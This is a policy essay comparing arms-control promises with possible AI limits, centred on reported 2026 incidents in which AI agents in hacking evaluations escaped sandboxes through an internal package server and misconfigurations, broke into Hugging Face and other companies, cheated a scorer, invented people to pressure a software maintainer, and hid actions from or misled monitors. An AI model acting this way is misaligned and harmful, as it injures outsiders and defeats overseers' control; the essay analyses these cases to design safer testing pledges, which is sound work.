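For AI, *h* depends heavily on what the actor believes. Suppose a developer thinks an activity has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that would do it 1,000 units of harm. Its expected harm is then 10, and with the other numbers unchanged it refrains. If it puts the chance at 0.1 percent, its expected harm is 1 and it goes ahead. Even at 1 percent, it may go ahead if it expects a rival to do so anyway, because its restraint would then prevent little of the harm.

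### What the 1963 test ban changed

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, an earlier limit on acts, shows what can happen when states have a good substitute for the banned act. In July 1962 the United States detonated a 1.4-megaton hydrogen bomb 400 km above the Pacific. The explosion disabled six satellites, four of them American, one British and one Soviet. Thirteen months later those three countries signed the treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground.

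The United States and the Soviet Union had also discussed banning all nuclear tests. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on distant instruments, so the United States wanted on-site inspections, but the two sides could not agree on how many. The narrower treaty needed no inspections because an explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive material that other countries can detect. Like space debris, this material was both harmful and evidence of who had caused it.

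By the usual counts, the three countries carried out about 575 tests before they signed, about 455 of them in environments where the treaty then banned testing. Between signing and their last tests in the early 1990s, they carried out about 1,215, all underground. Their average rate rose from about 32 tests a year to about 42. France and China did not sign, and together they carried out more than sixty further tests in the atmosphere, the last in 1980.

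The treaty therefore ended most of the fallout, except from Chinese and French tests and some leaks from underground tests, but nuclear weapons development continued. In terms of the condition, underground testing kept *b* small, which made the promise easy to keep but limited what it could achieve. The treaty still went further than the space promise has, because it was binding and both main rivals joined.

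### The case for stopping AI development earlier

Leaving nuclear weapons in place made some sense because people decide whether to use them. Some researchers believe that advanced AI could cause harm without anyone deciding that it should. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose halting development before anyone builds a system substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers such a system likely to cause human extinction if built with present methods.

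Their draft agreement would restrict training by the amount of computation it uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that computers perform. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval and monitoring. Training two existing open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times the upper limit, respectively. People could keep using existing models, and the agreement would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

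The coalition would also locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips. If a government or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could respond with diplomacy and sanctions, then escalate to other ways of disrupting the project.

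The draft would also restrict research, because better methods let developers do more with the same computation, and a limit on computation alone would soon stop working. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run at the lower threshold would match a run at the upper threshold today.

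Scher and colleagues want to act this early because nobody can reliably predict when in development a model will acquire dangerous abilities. Once a dangerous model exists, controlling it means controlling everyone who can run it, and running it takes far less computation than training it did. A model might also be able to pursue goals its developers did not intend. A rule against attacking computer networks or publishing a model's weights would come too late if the model could already escape its developers' control.

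A cap on training limits a capability, since it forbids building the system. If the same cap applies to military and civilian models, inspectors need not tell them apart, which avoids one of the difficulties that Vaynman and Volpe describe. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited missiles whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. The other difficulty remains, because inspectors would be working inside data centres that hold commercial and government secrets.

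Lamberth and Scharre, who favour limits on particular military uses, also consider computing hardware promising to control. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so controls can work even if some chips get through. These controls are much less effective once a trained model has spread. Lamberth and Scharre note that developers had published open equivalents of the language model GPT-3 within 14 months of its release.

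Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar cap on computation and asks when states should relax it. None of the treaties Finke reviewed sets specific conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for allowing further development. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

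A member could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began building one. This is a large concession to rivalry, because the halt could end four months after a single major member lost confidence in it.

Finke accepts that computation is only a proxy for danger. Limits on specified abilities, such as copying itself without human help or carrying out advanced cyberattacks, would target the danger more directly. But nobody has yet defined levels of ability in a way that still works when developers have reason to get around the definition. Computation is easier to measure, but the cap on it would stop some harmless models and perhaps miss some dangerous ones.

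### The case for narrower limits

A general halt has severe drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and there would be some risk of authoritarian abuse. The halt might last for decades. They also think it must cover every country, because an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction reason enough to accept these drawbacks, but concede that the political will does not yet exist.

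*Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024), by a researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, assumes that competition will continue. It argues that arms control should restrict the most destabilising uses of new technologies without trying to limit their development. States could promise, for example, not to launch cyber operations against one another's nuclear forces or the systems that command them. They could also keep their satellites at least 700 km from other countries' high-altitude satellites, some of which give warning of nuclear attack. Such informal commitments are faster to negotiate than treaties and easier to adapt as technology changes, but they are also easier to abandon and usually lack formal verification.

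Péczeli recommends starting with things states have already decided not to do, citing the American promise on anti-satellite tests as an example. Stating the decision publicly can help stigmatise the act and discourage rivals from starting. But a promise that requires a state to give up little may have little effect, as the record in space since 2022 suggests.

Capability limits have gaps too. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the major naval powers limited their battleships and aircraft carriers, and Péczeli notes that they then competed to build better ships of other kinds. States can respond to a limit on one means of war by turning to another, which is partly why Scher and colleagues would restrict chips, training and research all at once. Each added restriction closes a way around the agreement but also makes the agreement more expensive and harder to get states to sign.

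Whether it is better to limit an act or a capability depends on when the harm begins. If people cause most of the harm by misusing AI or giving it too much freedom, limits on those acts could prevent much of it and leave useful systems in place. But if a model can escape control during training or early internal testing, rules about its release and use come too late. Limits on dangerous tests might help in some of those cases, but only a limit on training would prevent the model from existing. States that take this risk seriously have a reason to prepare for a halt in training, even if they can agree only on narrower promises now.

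The two approaches can also work in sequence. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and Scharre and Lamberth find that successful agreements often build on earlier ones. But a first success can lead to complacency. Péczeli argues that after the 1922 treaty Britain and the United States expected further agreements and neglected their navies, which left them less able to deter Japan in the 1930s. Further agreements can also take decades. After the partial test ban of 1963, states did not open a treaty banning all nuclear tests for signature until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

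## Could developers renounce dangerous tests of AI systems?

In 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations' computers during exercises meant only to measure how well they could hack. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed such cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed a series of attempts that apparently did no harm. These incidents are the closest AI parallel to debris from a missile test, because they exposed outsiders to the effects of somebody else's experiment.

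In a typical exercise, testers give an agent a practice target and ask it to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep its actions from affecting anything outside. Testers often switch off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and actions, to measure what the underlying model can do. People outside the test then depend mainly on the sandbox for protection.

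### How the agents reached other people's computers

The largest incident originated in May and June, when OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to train several research models that it did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the exercises gave agents no internet access and no way to contact one another. The agents obtained both by misusing an internal server that supplied software packages. They left notes for one another on the server and used it to send requests to the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with the server's failure in early July did not grasp what it meant. They rebuilt the server and resumed cybersecurity evaluations.

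The main evaluation contained 898 hacking problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. By 8 July, agents stuck on these problems had found another way to exchange messages and get online, and they began looking for answers on other companies' systems. On 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Over the following week they gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

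Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, were involved between 7 and 13 July.

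The agents were cheating on a test. Most already had the correct flag, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to look for a way to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check, and the intrusion did not improve the agents' results.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during these runs. All three cases took place in environments built by Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

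In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In the third case, which is the most like debris, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public registry of Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it, including one belonging to a security company that Mythos 5 had no information about.

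Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, and changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures in the models' behaviour. After rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 case with altered evidence, it concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Stronger hints that the systems were real barely changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

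AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access in every run so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In ten runs, agents took actions on the live internet that nobody had asked for. AISI counted 19 of these actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, shut down every run within an hour, and found no resulting harm.

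Meta has said less about its case. In a statement carried by The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), it said that a mistake by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the statement brief and vague. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the company's internal systems.

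### What the developers halted

The space pledge has no end date. The AI halts of 2026 covered more activities but lasted days or weeks.

| Organisation | What it halted | When | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cyber evaluations | From 23 July | Internal and external ones by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | Most training by 31 August, with some exercises still paused |
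| AISI | Its highest-risk cyber evaluations | After 28 July | Most evaluation activity around 1 October |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in August | Its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its frontier models, and internal use of them | 11 days in September | Training and internal use on 1 October |

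Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company did before restarting. It built a classifier that detects when an agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, blocks the action and alerts a person. It also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a list of precautions. AISI tightened its control of internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and redesigned its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

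OpenAI had to pause training twice. *Path to Astra*, an OpenAI post of September 2026, gives the length of the August pause and the date the largest run restarted. By late August, OpenAI had strengthened its sandboxes and required monitoring of the reasoning its agents write down as they work. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in September a research model still used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, adds that OpenAI announced the second pause hours after disclosing that agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer.

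The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of the pause. The company set teams of agents to attack its defences, and some escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. It fixed the flaws the agents had used and restarted training with internet access blocked. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

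These halts are evidence that developers will stop profitable work after their own systems have harmed someone. But each organisation decided for itself when it was safe to restart, and OpenAI told the Associated Press that it expected to have to pause again. A standing promise would have to specify in advance which tests are off limits, so that developers do not find out only after someone else is harmed.

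### A one-sentence pledge

A promise modelled on the American one might read: "We will not conduct offensive cyber tests of AI models with safeguards removed and a route to the public internet." Developers could keep their models and continue testing them as long as each test lacked at least one of these dangerous conditions, but the wording has gaps, as the space wording does.

A promise not to "conduct" dangerous tests would be too narrow because outside organizations often build or run tests of developers' models. Irregular built the environments in both the Anthropic and Meta cases, and AISI tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The promise should therefore also cover tests that a developer commissions or provides a model for.

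If a promise ruled out only "offensive" tests, a developer could call the same exercise defensive because it wanted to find and repair flaws, much as American officials described the 2008 shot as a safety measure. It would be better to define the test by the agent's task, which is to get into a computer without permission. Even then, the promise would not cover agents doing ordinary work. Condon reports that OpenAI agents gathering information from the Securities and Exchange Commission's website posted it elsewhere on the internet, although nobody had told them to.

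A promise to renounce only dangerous tests would leave out training, where OpenAI's agents first learned to contact one another and get online. Training and evaluation tasks can be nearly identical, so a developer could run the same exercise and call it training.

The term "safeguards removed" is vague. Anthropic's models in the July cases had no classifiers but kept their safety training, and a developer could leave one weak filter running and claim to comply. The safeguards on the public version of a model would be a clearer standard, and they also seem to work. Anthropic found that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it first reported. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

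The most serious ambiguity is in the phrase "a route to the public internet," which might mean a connection the tester provides on purpose or any connection that turns out to exist.

| Incident | How agents got online | Breach if only deliberate access counts | Breach if any route counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | They exploited flaws in an internal server | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Testers left access open by mistake | No | Yes |
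| Meta | A contractor left access open by mistake | No | Yes |
| AISI | Testers allowed access | Yes | Yes |

On the narrow reading, the pledge would have ruled out only AISI's exercise, the one that apparently harmed nobody. A developer could have kept the pledge while its agents broke into Hugging Face. The phrase also leaves out private networks, including a supplier's or customer's network that an agent might reach without going online.

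A better sentence would be: "We will not train or test AI agents to break into computers without our public safeguards, or have others do so, unless we have sealed the agents off from every system whose owner has not agreed to take part." This version protects anyone the test might harm, whatever network connects them to it. It would also permit tests against companies that volunteer. Its weak point is the word "sealed," since OpenAI believed in July that it had sealed its agents off.

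Three American agencies have since tried to define such failures, in voluntary practices published on 16 October for handling incidents in AI training and evaluation. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a control incident as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. That definition would fit the OpenAI case well. In Anthropic's cases, Claude had been instructed to attack but not told which systems were off limits, so a developer could argue that it had followed its instructions. A pledge would be safer if its only criterion were whether an agent had got into someone's computers without their consent.

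### Simulated networks as the empty point in space

The AI equivalent of firing a missile at an empty point in space is a test on a simulated network with no connection to anyone else's computers. Developers can learn a great deal from such tests.

In December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulation of a fictional research company's network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the research systems in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and told them only what to achieve. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months building the network, and that a model solved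 it the first time it was used.

This kind of substitution weakens the promise for missiles, but it is mostly an advantage for AI tests. Developers, governments and potential victims benefit from knowing what a model can do, and a simulation can provide much of that knowledge without putting anyone else's systems at risk.

The substitute also works less well for AI in some respects. An interceptor aimed at an empty point has nothing to hit, but an agent in a simulated network may look for a real target if it can get out. Configuration mistakes in these networks are common. Even Zero Energy had a misconfigured router that let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. That only made the exercise easier, but a different mistake gave Anthropic's models access to real companies.

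Agents also need software to work with. In July, OpenAI tried to supply it without full internet access, but the agents got out through the server it used to do this. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes a stricter approach of training and evaluating models in offline environments. Checking that an environment is isolated is also difficult, because the obvious method is to ask an agent to break out. When OpenAI did this in September, some agents reached the live internet, so the check itself could have breached the pledge. Anthropic recommends running such checks without internet access and under close supervision, ideally with the whole sandbox inside a second one.

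A simulation also can't fully show what a model could do in the outside world. Zero Energy had no human defenders, no real users and none of the cloud services most companies rely on. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. A more realistic simulation would help, but it would also make it harder for a model to tell practice targets from real ones if the simulation's isolation failed. In Anthropic's cases, Claude repeatedly explained away signs that it had left the exercise.

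### What a broader ban would leave unknown

Developers could instead promise to renounce all offensive cyber tests. That promise would be easier to define and would remove the need to judge whether a sandbox was secure. But it would require developers to give up far more than the space promise requires of states, because the two kinds of test serve different purposes.

A destructive missile test mainly shows that a weapon works. A state that never runs one may be less sure of its missile, but nobody else is worse off. An AI evaluation can also show that a weapon works, since a developer that watches its model take over a network learns that the model could take over an enemy's. But the evaluation also reveals a danger to people who can act on it. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. After Zero Energy, the National Cyber Security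 Centre told British organisations to reconsider their own risks. A model that nobody has tested can still hack, and its developer would release it without knowing how well.

Governments want more of this information. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that the White House completed a voluntary testing framework in early August, weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. That month, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. Both efforts aim to make testing safer and more regular.

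The narrower pledge would still give up some information. AISI had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way, and saw it only because it had left the internet open. Anthropic admits that it did not foresee behaviour this serious from its pre-release testing. It has since recreated parts of the incidents in simulation. In one hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, versus about 30 percent for two newer models. Sealed tests can therefore detect this kind of recklessness once testers know to look for it. But the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about inferring what they would do in a real network.

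For this reason, both Anthropic and AISI allow exceptions. Anthropic's rules for outside testers forbid internet access by default but allow it in some evaluations, after considering whether monitors could reliably detect and stop an agent that exceeded its task. AISI now requires a positive reason for granting internet access. These rules are sensible, but a public pledge with the same exception would resemble the submarine rule of the First World War, which allowed attacks under certain conditions and soon broke down. Developers could keep the pledge absolute by limiting live tests to systems whose owners had agreed to them. They could not then observe how an agent treats strangers who do not know about the test, but the purpose of the pledge is to protect those strangers.

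### Why good intentions are not enough

A government has to decide to fire a missile at a satellite, so it can keep a promise not to do so through intention alone. In these AI cases, nobody at the companies or at AISI had decided to attack an outsider. The developer decided how much care to take over a very large number of runs.

Even a small risk adds up at that scale. If each run independently has a chance *q* of leading to a break-in, the chance of at least one break-in in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. Anthropic's first review found that six of 141,006 runs led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, the chance of at least one break-in would be 35 percent over 10,000 runs and 88 percent over 50,000. These figures are only an illustration, because the true risk varies widely with the model and the exercise, and four of the six runs involved the same exercise. In AISI's exercise,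 with the internet open and some tasks set up wrongly, agents exceeded their instructions in about 8 percent of runs.

A useful pledge therefore has to name precautions as well as a forbidden act. The incidents suggest several that might have helped. An outside team should try to break the seal before the test begins, and the instructions should state which systems are off limits. The task should be solvable, or the agent should have an acceptable way to give up. During the July incident, 93 percent of the problems that OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board were among the 198 that no model had solved.

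The test also needs monitoring as it runs. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But when Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation misled them. Anthropic's separate monitors for blocking actions in real time reliably caught such behaviour. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

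This makes the promise hard to word. If every escape counts as a breach, no developer can be certain of keeping the promise, and cautious ones may refuse to make it. If an escape counts only when the developer was careless, developers can describe almost any failure as an unlucky misconfiguration. One solution is to require the same response to every escape, whoever was at fault. A developer whose agent reached an outsider's system would have to stop all similar tests immediately, tell the people affected, and restart only after an independent team had checked the repairs.

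Most of this would only make existing practice compulsory. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations the day it found signs of trouble, and OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Requiring independent approval before a restart would be new, although some outside evaluators who could provide it are already gaining access. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control." OpenAI then announced agreements with four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, METR, will examine the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The agreements allow the evaluators to study OpenAI's systems and publish reports, but ITPro does not mention any power to block a restart.

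## Could developers renounce certain releases and uses?

A promise about testing stops mattering once a developer has finished measuring a model. The developer could also promise to limit who may then use the model and for what. Publishing a model's weights is the closest match to a debris-making test.

### What published weights share with debris

Publishing weights is a single, public act. The developer announces it and wants people to download the files, so there is normally no doubt about who did it or when. It is also permanent. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model, but loses all these options once other people hold copies. A model trained to refuse harmful requests will still do so after publication, but anyone with the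 weights can often undo that training easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers did not need to undo its training and just tried again a few times.

People who don't use an open model still bear part of the risk of its release. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment from October 2026 with GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The researchers gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Firefox users face that risk whether or not they use GLM 5.3, much as satellite owners face debris from another country's test.

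Air drag eventually clears debris from low orbits, but copies of a model can last indefinitely. A published model may become less dangerous as people repair the flaws it can find, or more dangerous as others modify it. Some models are also too big for most individuals to run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports that the files for Kimi K3, another Chinese model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and that one recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. A well-funded criminal group or a government could still run it.

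The biggest difference is that open models are useful. A hospital or law firm can run one on its own machines without sending confidential data to the developer. Users can adapt it to their work and rely on it not to change or disappear. AISI needs access to weights for some of its safety research. Open models also push prices down. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* cites an estimate by Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind Firefox, that the price of performance comparable to GPT-4 fell fiftyfold in three years. Mozilla credits open models with much of that fall, although it campaigns for them.

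A promise never to publish any weights would sacrifice all of this. A narrower one might read: "We will not publish the weights of a model that can break into a well-defended network without human help." This still limits only the act of publishing, because the developer may build the model, use it and sell access to it. But whether the promise applies depends on what the model can do, so somebody has to choose a test and a pass mark. The test would also have to cover modified versions, since a model that can't break into such a network when it is published might be able to after someone else trains it for a few more weeks.

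### How many months would restraint buy?

If one developer withholds a model, the public will get an equivalent when another developer publishes one. Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones give a rough idea of how long that takes.

| Source | What it compares | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
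| Mozilla, September 2026, in Tom's Hardware | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

The newest estimate comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), which measured how many days open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

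AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it has fewer such networks than short tasks.

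It is unclear whether the gap between open models and the frontier is closing. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025, so the gap in hacking ability had narrowed by mid-2026. But Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general capability grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Developers can also tune their models to well-known public tests, which could make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

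OpenAI and Anthropic already keep the weights of their best models private, mostly for commercial reasons, and the lag exists partly because they do. These figures therefore don't show that a new promise from a closed developer would add four months of delay. A promise from either company would mainly confirm what it was already doing, as the American promise on missile tests did.

A promise from a developer that does publish its best models would change more. Suppose that developer's open model is *L*₁ days behind the frontier and the next-best open model is *L*₂ days behind. If the first developer had withheld its model, the best open model would be *L*₂ − *L*₁ days further behind. Using Raschka's figures, and assuming that Amazon's model is the next best, withholding Kimi K3.1 Pro would have put the best open model 177 − 93 = 84 days further behind. These figures are from a single day,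 but they suggest that one open developer's restraint would delay open models by weeks or a few months. A year's delay would require restraint from every developer able to publish an equivalent model within that year.

A short delay can still be useful. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Three months would be more than enough time for most browser updates to reach users. It would help less with factories and hospitals that run old software for years, and very little with a danger that nobody can patch, such as help with making a biological weapon.

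### Models that developers held back

Developers withheld or restricted several closed models in 2026. AISI found in April that two of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public. The Los Angeles Times said this was because the model was too powerful and unpredictable, and reported that people across industry and government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon.

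OpenAI took a narrower step in September with GPT-6 Astra, the first model to receive its safety framework's highest rating for cyber risk, "Critical". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model but reserved its full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Later that month OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

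In the first two cases the developer worried mainly about what people might do with the model, and in the third about what the model might do without being asked. All three show that a developer will sometimes give up a release, or part of one. But each decision was made by one developer alone, covered one model, and could be reversed. None of the withheld releases would have made the model's weights public, so the companies could have withdrawn each one later.

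Holding a model back also works only for a while. If open models stay six to seven months behind on hacking, one would match Mythos Preview's April performance in about October or November 2026. AISI cautions that its estimates do not predict whether open developers will repeat jumps as large as Mythos Preview's.

Selling access to a dangerous model can help others publish a similar one sooner. Through distillation, a developer can cheaply copy some of another model's abilities by training its own model on that model's answers. The Los Angeles Times reports that a White House memo accused Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale, but did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing it. A developer that promised only to withhold a dangerous model's weights could keep that promise, sell access to the model, and still help someone else publish a similar one.

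### Uses that the law already forbids

A promise about uses would have more precedent in law. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain practices, including scraping facial images to build recognition databases and inferring people's political opinions from their physical features. These bans don't cover the underlying abilities, so a company barred from building such a database may still own a model that can recognise faces.

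A law amending the Act came into force in July 2026 and added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The bans apply from 2 December, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A ban on making such images does not outlaw image generators, which have many legitimate uses, but it may affect how developers build them, because a model's training data and safety training largely determine whether it can produce this material.

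*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined how common this approach is. It covered the European Union and nineteen countries and territories, from Kenya to Japan. None was home to a company that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Five researchers spent June and July 2026 searching official texts for rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. They accepted only primary sources, recorded where they had searched and found nothing, and had outside experts check the results for each jurisdiction.

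One paper found 127 prohibitions in laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills. Ninety forbid a use, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid a harmful outcome. About half of the use bans are legally binding, compared with about a fifth of the capability bans. Ten of the capability bans come from the United Arab Emirates.

Schwab and colleagues contrast this with the international debate, which they say focuses largely on capabilities. Like Vaynman and Volpe, they point out that authorities can enforce a ban on a use only after someone breaks it, whereas an inspector can test for a capability before release.

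The existing bans also seldom address the most severe dangers. Schwab and colleagues found only one that addresses chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none that addresses offensive hacking, though they excluded defence and national security rules, which may contain such bans. In the European Union, Brazil, Britain and Taiwan, all but one of the bans deal with manipulation, children's safety or human rights. Governments have tended to ban what they already had a way to ban under their criminal law or online-safety rules.

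The governments in the study do not host the leading developers, so they have little power over what a model can do when it arrives. The study leaves out the United States and China, which have that power. The popularity of use bans among the governments studied is therefore weak evidence that such bans are the better tool for severe dangers.

The study also shows a weakness in absolute rules. Of the 39 absolute bans it covers, 27 include no stated way of detecting a breach. Conditional bans more often include one, because they tend to be part of regulatory systems that already have supervisors. So although the submarine rule of the First World War suggested that a ban with exceptions breaks down more easily, an absolute promise about AI would still need someone whose job is to check it.

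### What the Global Call for AI Red Lines would forbid

The best-known proposal for international prohibitions is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which asks governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a non-profit, run the campaign, which began in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. Its supporters include more than 300 prominent figures, among them 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. One of the researchers behind the middle-power study works for The Future Society.

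The campaign uses "red line" to mean a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to allow in any circumstances. It gives ten examples but does not endorse a particular list. It labels six as limits on uses and four as limits on behaviours, meaning what AI systems can do. Sorting the examples by what an actor would have to give up divides them differently.

| What the example would forbid | Examples | Kind of limit |
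|---|---|---|
| Using AI for a specified purpose | Mass surveillance, posing as a human, sexual abuse of children, control of nuclear launches, killing without meaningful human control | Act |
| Releasing or deploying a system with a dangerous ability | Agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction, superhuman persuasion used on large populations | Act, but only for systems with that ability |
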